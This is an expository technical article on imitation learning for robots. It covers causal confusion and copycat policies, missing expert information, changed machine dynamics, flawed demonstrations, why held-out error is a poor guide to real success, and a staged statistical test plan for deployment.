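On a real robot that threads a belt around two pulleys, steering raised the success rate from 55 percent (22 of 40 trials) to 75 percent (30 of 40). In another task, the robot's wrist camera started with neither the cup nor the saucer in view. Without steering, the policy moved the arm the wrong way until it reached its joint limit. With steering, the robot tilted the camera down, found the objects and finished the task.

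These success rates show that steering helps, but they don't measure how well the alarm works on its own. In one plotted run without steering, two robot arms missed a hand-over and the distance rose sharply as the failure happened, which would have been too late for a person to step in. Sun and Song say their method corrects only short, local deviations. It also looks only one chunk ahead, so it can have the same weakness as an ordinary density limit, which is that the robot may be unable to remain in the nearest familiar state or continue from it.

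The policy could also learn from the unfamiliar situation while it is running. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, first train a policy on expert and supplementary data, using behavior cloning weighted by a discriminator's scores. When their system detects a shift, it treats the robot's recent experience as more supplementary data and trains on it in the same way. It updates only then, because constant updates could damage what the policy already does well. Yoon and Seo report better adaptation than their baselines on simulated robots with added noise. The approach is riskier than steering back, since the discriminator must score actions in the states where it has the least data, and a wrong score changes the policy itself.

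## Failures that staying near the data does not prevent, and how to test for them

An alarm for unfamiliar states does not go off when a policy fails in familiar ones. The policy may rely on the wrong input or lack information that the expert had. The machine may have changed since the demonstrations were recorded, or the demonstrations may be bad. Uncertainty measures tend to miss these failures because they are low wherever data are plentiful.

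### Copying the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies cloned from the same recordings. Both receive images of the road, but the first policy's images also show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The symptom of this error, called causal confusion, is that the policy performs worse when it is given more information.

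"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the inputs of standard tasks. In Atari games, the previous action was drawn as a number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, policies given the number had a lower held-out loss than policies without it, but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites an earlier study of driving in a video game, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the policies drove, the one given past positions needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

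Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study the most common form of this failure, which they call the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer past actions from its inputs, often from just two consecutive camera frames. To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the expert's runs and then on the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict on all six simulated robots, with an error 8 times lower than the expert's on Hopper and almost 40 times lower on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

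### Is it a causal problem?

De Haan et al. attribute the failure to a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them look connected. Braking a moment ago turns on the light and also makes braking now more likely. Drivers therefore brake more often when the light is on than they would if someone switched it on by hand, and a policy has to learn how they would act in the second case.

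Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing was hidden in these experiments, so the failure is ordinary covariate shift from too little data or a poorly suited policy class. The expert responds the same way to a given combination of road, light and previous action however it came about, so cloning can learn that response if the inputs include all three. In their own tests, adding the previous action often did little harm. The score stayed at 500 on CartPole and fell only from 4388 to 4338 on HalfCheetah, so the drop on Walker2d was not typical.

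The two accounts lead to similar predictions when data are limited. In experiments by de Haan's group, policies given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. Informative examples are rare. The driver described earlier switches pedals once every hundred frames, so only 100 of 10,000 frames contradict the rule "repeat the last action".

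De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs (ten inputs give 1,024 subsets). They then find the right subset by querying the expert or by running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards. A team that can't query the expert or run trials can't choose this way, and the subset with the lowest held-out error may be one that includes the brake light.

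Wen and colleagues' method needs only demonstrations. It trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the current action, so training does not push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. This improved performance significantly in their tests, but it targets only one shortcut, relying on the previous action. *BPP* (2026) warns that long histories also let a policy rely on other irrelevant temporal patterns.

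### Adding and removing history

Newer policies don't always copy their previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the error in predicting the next action from the previous one, for both the expert and the policy, and divided the expert's error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. Policies trained by regression had ratios above 1, but diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, so their actions depended on earlier ones much less than the expert's did. Training the diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones brought the ratio close to 1 and raised their success rate.

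Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained almost 200 policies and found that the effect of history depends on the task, the network and the amount of data. With half the usual number of demonstrations, longer histories hurt performance at pushing a block and at fitting a square nut onto a peg, but not at lifting an object, and the harm shrank as data increased. One common network design failed badly with long histories, but another coped well. They suspect that overfitting worsens covariate shift, which is close to Spencer's explanation, and note that nobody has rigorously established causal confusion for diffusion policies.

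A team therefore has to test its own policy:

1. Train two policies on the same data, one with and one without the history or any other input that reveals past actions, such as speed or an indicator light.
2. Compare their held-out errors twice, over all steps and over only those steps where the expert changes action. A policy that only repeats the last action does well on the first measure but is wrong at every change.
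3. If the previous action is a separate input, change it while leaving everything else as recorded. A policy that usually follows the altered input is copying.
4. If trials or a simulator are available, run both policies. When the one with more information has the lower held-out error but does worse in use, it has probably learned a shortcut.

The test can also show that the policy needs its history. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on histories of one to ten observations. When they then gave the policies only the latest observation, success fell by 3.5 to 22 percentage points. With five observations, success stayed within about 2 points of the full-history result. This comparison is fair because training included short histories. A shortened history would be an unfamiliar input to a policy trained only on long ones.

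### When the expert knew something the policy cannot see

Suppose a driver hears by radio whether the road around a bend is clear or blocked. The road is blocked half the time, and the camera records the same picture either way. The driver goes ahead if the road is clear and brakes if it is blocked. The penalty is 1 for hitting the obstacle and 0.1 for stopping needlessly.

| Policy | Hits the obstacle | Stops needlessly | Expected cost |
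|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Clone, brakes half the time | 25% | 25% | 0.275 |
| Always brakes | 0% | 50% | 0.05 |

The recordings pair one picture with two actions, each half the time, and a well-trained clone reproduces those proportions. Going from 100 recordings to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated share of braking from 5 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate stays near one half. Every policy given only the picture disagrees with the expert half the time. Always braking is much less harmful than cloning, but the recordings don't show this because they don't include how harmful each mistake is.

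A learned dynamics model makes the problem worse. The expert, who had a radio, drove on only when the road was clear, so driving on always ends well in the recordings. Every model in an ensemble will therefore predict that driving on is safe, and a penalty on disagreement between the models won't correct the error. Supplementary data from drivers without a radio would correct it, because they would sometimes meet the obstacle.

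Including past actions in the policy's input can hide the problem. Suppose the approach to the bend takes 100 steps and the driver presses the same pedal throughout. On held-out data, a policy that sees the driver's previous action must guess at the first step but can predict the other 99 perfectly, so its error is 0.5 percent. In use, the previous action is the policy's own, so it repeats its first guess even though that guess carries no information about the road. In half of all runs, it presses the wrong pedal at every step.

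The two sides agree on this kind of case. Spencer's group accepts that a hidden confounder leads to poor performance even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake light this way, with the hazard that made the driver brake as the hidden variable. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example in which imitation is impossible because the learner has no access to the speed limit. Querying the expert wouldn't necessarily help either, since at the bend the expert would keep giving two different labels for the same picture.

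The first remedy is to compare the policy's inputs with a list of everything the expert could see, hear, feel or remember. If an input is missing, the team can add a sensor or include enough history to infer it. If the demonstrations haven't been recorded yet, the expert can work from the policy's camera feed. Otherwise someone has to decide which action is safest without the missing information, such as braking at the bend, and program it as a rule.

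### When the machine has changed

Worn motors, heavier loads and new tires change what an action does. Suppose the next state is s′ = s + ba, where s is the current deviation, a is the action and b is the strength of the motor. When b = 1, the expert's rule a = −s brings any deviation to zero in one step, and a perfect copy of this rule has no held-out error. If a replacement motor has b = 0.5, the deviation halves at each step, so the policy still corrects it, but more slowly. If b = 2.5, the next state is −1.5s, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 50 percent at each step. This happens even though the policy starts in a familiar state and does exactly what the expert would have done on the old machine.

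Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, tested how well imitation from fixed data works under such changes. They start with a behavior foundation model, a network trained in advance on a large set of exploratory transitions. A short vector z selects one of the many policies it can produce. The standard method imitates an expert by searching for the z whose policy best matches a few demonstrations. Their two robust versions instead minimize the loss under the worst mix of states that a limited change in dynamics could produce. RBFM-Light allows any mix within a certain distance of the recorded one. RBFM-Heavy also requires the mix to satisfy a flow condition that rules out impossible ones, as DrilDICE does.

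A formula in the paper shows how much a small change can matter. If the probabilities of the next state change by at most ε′ everywhere, the distribution of visited states changes by at most

γε′ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and both changes are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1. With ε′ = 0.01, the limit is 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.99 for γ = 0.99. Over a long horizon, a 1 percent change in the dynamics could therefore take the policy almost entirely out of the recorded states.

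Agrawal and colleagues tested twelve tasks on three simulated robots, with four demonstrations per task, while altering gravity, body mass, friction, motor strength or the stiffness of the ground. In most settings the standard method lost the most performance, RBFM-Heavy kept the most, and the gap grew with the size of the change. Finding z took 1 minute with the standard method, 5 with RBFM-Light and 10 with RBFM-Heavy, compared with more than five hours for earlier robust methods that train a policy for each task. With 100,000 pretraining transitions no method was clearly better, and a consistent gap appeared only at 1 million.

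These results don't cover the stronger motor in the example. The robust objective reweights the states but still compares the policy with the expert's old actions. A policy that copies the expert perfectly has zero loss under any weights, so the objective cannot improve it. The method can help if the copy is imperfect and the expert's old behavior would still work on the changed machine. If the right actions have changed, the team needs new data about the machine. A simple check is to replay short sequences of recorded commands from matching starting positions and see whether the machine ends up where it did before.

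### When the demonstrations are poor or mixed

A policy trained to stay near its demonstrations can keep their faults. Suppose operators skip a safety check in 20 percent of runs. A clone that samples its actions in the recorded proportions will skip it just as often, and an uncertainty measure will not flag the skips as unusual. A clone that always takes the most likely action will never skip the check, but it would skip it every time if operators had skipped it in 60 percent of runs.

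Giving more weight to data from a trusted expert can help, but the weights are difficult to estimate when that expert left only a few runs. A common formula sets the weight of a state-action pair to d/(1 − d), where d is a discriminator's estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Raising d from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 49 to 99, so an error of one percentage point in that range can double it. Yoon and Seo point out that a discriminator tends to become biased when the supplementary data far outnumber the expert's, and that density ratios estimated from little expert data are noisy. They stabilize training by pulling d toward a second estimate, computed from separate models of the expert's and the other drivers' behavior. In their tests, the discriminator then learned faster and more steadily.

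This kind of weighting cannot find a fault that the trusted expert shares, because the discriminator measures only resemblance to that expert. Finding such a fault requires an outcome measure or a reviewer who knows the task. If the reviewer watches 60 randomly chosen demonstrations and finds no serious faults, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 5 percent of all the demonstrations contain one.

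### Why held-out error is a poor guide

A team that cannot ask the expert again may want to choose among policies by held-out error. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tests whether this works on a low-cost robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down. It scores 82 saved networks of four types on 25 demonstrations that an earlier study of the same arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), had held out, and compares the scores with 930 real trials.

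Within each of the four types, networks with lower error in their predicted actions tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation, which is −1 if lower error always means more success, ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success just as well, and held-out error did not predict success among networks that differed only in their random seed. Across the four types, the relationship was almost reversed, and higher error went with more success, with a correlation of +0.90 at 200 demonstrations. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

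This is partly because some policies never started to move. For one type, SmolVLA, error predicted success well (−0.81) once the trials without movement were left out. The paper therefore recommends reporting failures to start separately from failures after starting. The choice of error measure also matters. For the policies trained by removing noise, the training loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29 percent. Stopping training when that loss began to rise would therefore have been too early.

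One task on one arm can't settle the question, but a much larger simulated study by Yang and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They trained 50 policies on 23 kitchen tasks and ran about 350,000 test episodes. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised success for every network size, but increasing the network size did not have the same effect. The table shows averages over two training seeds with 2,900 demonstrations per task.

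| Network size (parameters) | Held-out action error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.109 | 54.6% |
| 85 million | 0.091 | 59.5% |
| 219 million | 0.084 | 60.3% |
| 649 million | 0.084 | 58.3% |
| 1.49 billion | 0.087 | 59.5% |

The 649-million-parameter network had 8 percent less error than the 85-million-parameter one but succeeded slightly less often. Yang's group suggests that the demonstrations lack variety, since software generated them by transforming a fixed set of human runs. If so, a larger network can fit the same behavior more closely without learning to handle new situations.

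A policy that always crashes can have lower held-out error than one that never does. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) equally often. A policy that always steers straight at it (0) has a squared error of 1. A policy that picks a side at random never hits the obstacle, but it matches the expert half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2.

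Held-out error is still useful for noticing that training has gone wrong or that more data would help. It shouldn't be used to choose between different kinds of policy, or between policies of the same kind trained with different seeds.

### Settings tuned where the policy is tested

Published results often depend on choices that a team can't repeat without running trials. Agrawal and colleagues had to choose how large a change in dynamics their method should prepare for. They tried five values on one robot under changed ground stiffness, picked the one with the best trade-off, and used it in all their experiments. That was reasonable for comparing methods, but the choice relied on scores from the changed environment, which the method is supposed to work without.

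Choosing the best saved network by its test score also inflates the result. Suppose ten networks all succeed half the time and each gets 20 trials. On average, the best of them will succeed in about 67 percent of its trials by luck. Testing the chosen network in new trials would bring the estimate back to about 50 percent. Yang's group avoided the problem in its kitchen experiments by always testing the last network saved. Before adopting a published method, a team should look up how the researchers chose the network, the penalty weight and the number of actions executed at a time. If the researchers used test scores to choose them, the team should expect worse results than those published.

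### Scoring a policy in a learned model

A learned dynamics model can replace some trials. The team runs each policy in the model many times and counts successes or adds up costs. Unlike held-out error, this score depends on states the policy itself reaches.

The score is circular if the policy was trained in the same model, because training has already searched for actions that the model wrongly rewards. In the highway experiments with MPUR, the policy with the lower predicted cost crashed after 15 meters. Scoring the policy in a second model is a better test, especially if that model has different training data. At the blocked bend, two models fitted to the same expert's recordings would both give driving on a good score. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors and fragmented evaluation practices among the field's persistent problems.

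Before relying on such a score, a team should compare it with real success on its own machine. The comparison needs several policies of different quality, none of them trained in the model, and enough real trials of each to rank them. A useless score would rank three policies correctly one time in six, and five policies one time in 120. Some of the policies should be similar in quality, because a score can separate good policies from terrible ones and still fail to identify the better of two good ones, as held-out error did among seeds.

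If the team can't run real trials, it can't validate the score. It can still reject a policy that fails in the model, but success there isn't enough to justify deploying it.

### A staged test plan

The plan below is for a task that requires a success rate of at least 90 percent, with a person ready to stop the machine. A serious failure is one that could injure someone or cause expensive damage. The team should write down what counts as success and as a serious failure before it starts.

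| Stage | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recordings | Someone who knows the task reviews 60 random demonstrations | Any of them contains a serious fault |
| 2. Inputs | Compare policies with and without history on held-out steps where the expert changes action | The chosen policy misses more than 20% of the changes |
| 3. Machine | Repeat short recorded command sequences and measure the dynamics model's error on 200 well-separated transitions | More than 20 errors exceed the 95th percentile of the errors on old held-out data |
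| 4. Separate model or simulator | 300 runs, 100 of them with pushes or delays | Fewer than 270 runs succeed |
| 5. First real trials | 20 supervised runs, half of them starting slightly off the expert's path | The fifth failure or the first serious one occurs |
| 6. Confirmation | 61 supervised runs from new starting conditions, with the policy and all settings fixed | The third failure or the first serious one occurs |
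| 7. Supervised use | 300 runs in normal operation | The first serious failure occurs |

The limits in stages 2 and 4 are judgments that a team should adapt to its task. The others follow from statistics, assuming independent runs. In stage 3, an unchanged machine would produce about 10 large errors, and would produce more than 20 in only about one test in a thousand. In stage 5, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 4 percent chance of reaching five failures, while one that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance.

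Passing stage 6 shows with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is above 90 percent under the tested conditions. A policy needs a true rate well above 90 percent to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 95 percent it passes 41 percent of the time, and with 98 percent it passes 88 percent of the time. Repeating the stage until the policy passes would invalidate the 95 percent confidence, because a policy with a true rate of exactly 90 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt but a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in five.

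In stages 5 and 6, the team should separately count runs in which the policy never starts, since these failures are more likely to come from copied pauses or missing information than from accumulated drift. If failures mostly follow a push or a start off the demonstrated path, the policy has not learned to recover, and more demonstrations of normal operation are unlikely to help.

Three hundred runs without a serious failure put the rate of such failures below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such runs, and use on a public road or in a hospital may require far more. Supervision has to continue until there are enough such runs for the harm a failure could cause. The team should start again from stage 2 after any retraining, and from stage 3 after a change to the machine, such as a new gripper or a moved camera.
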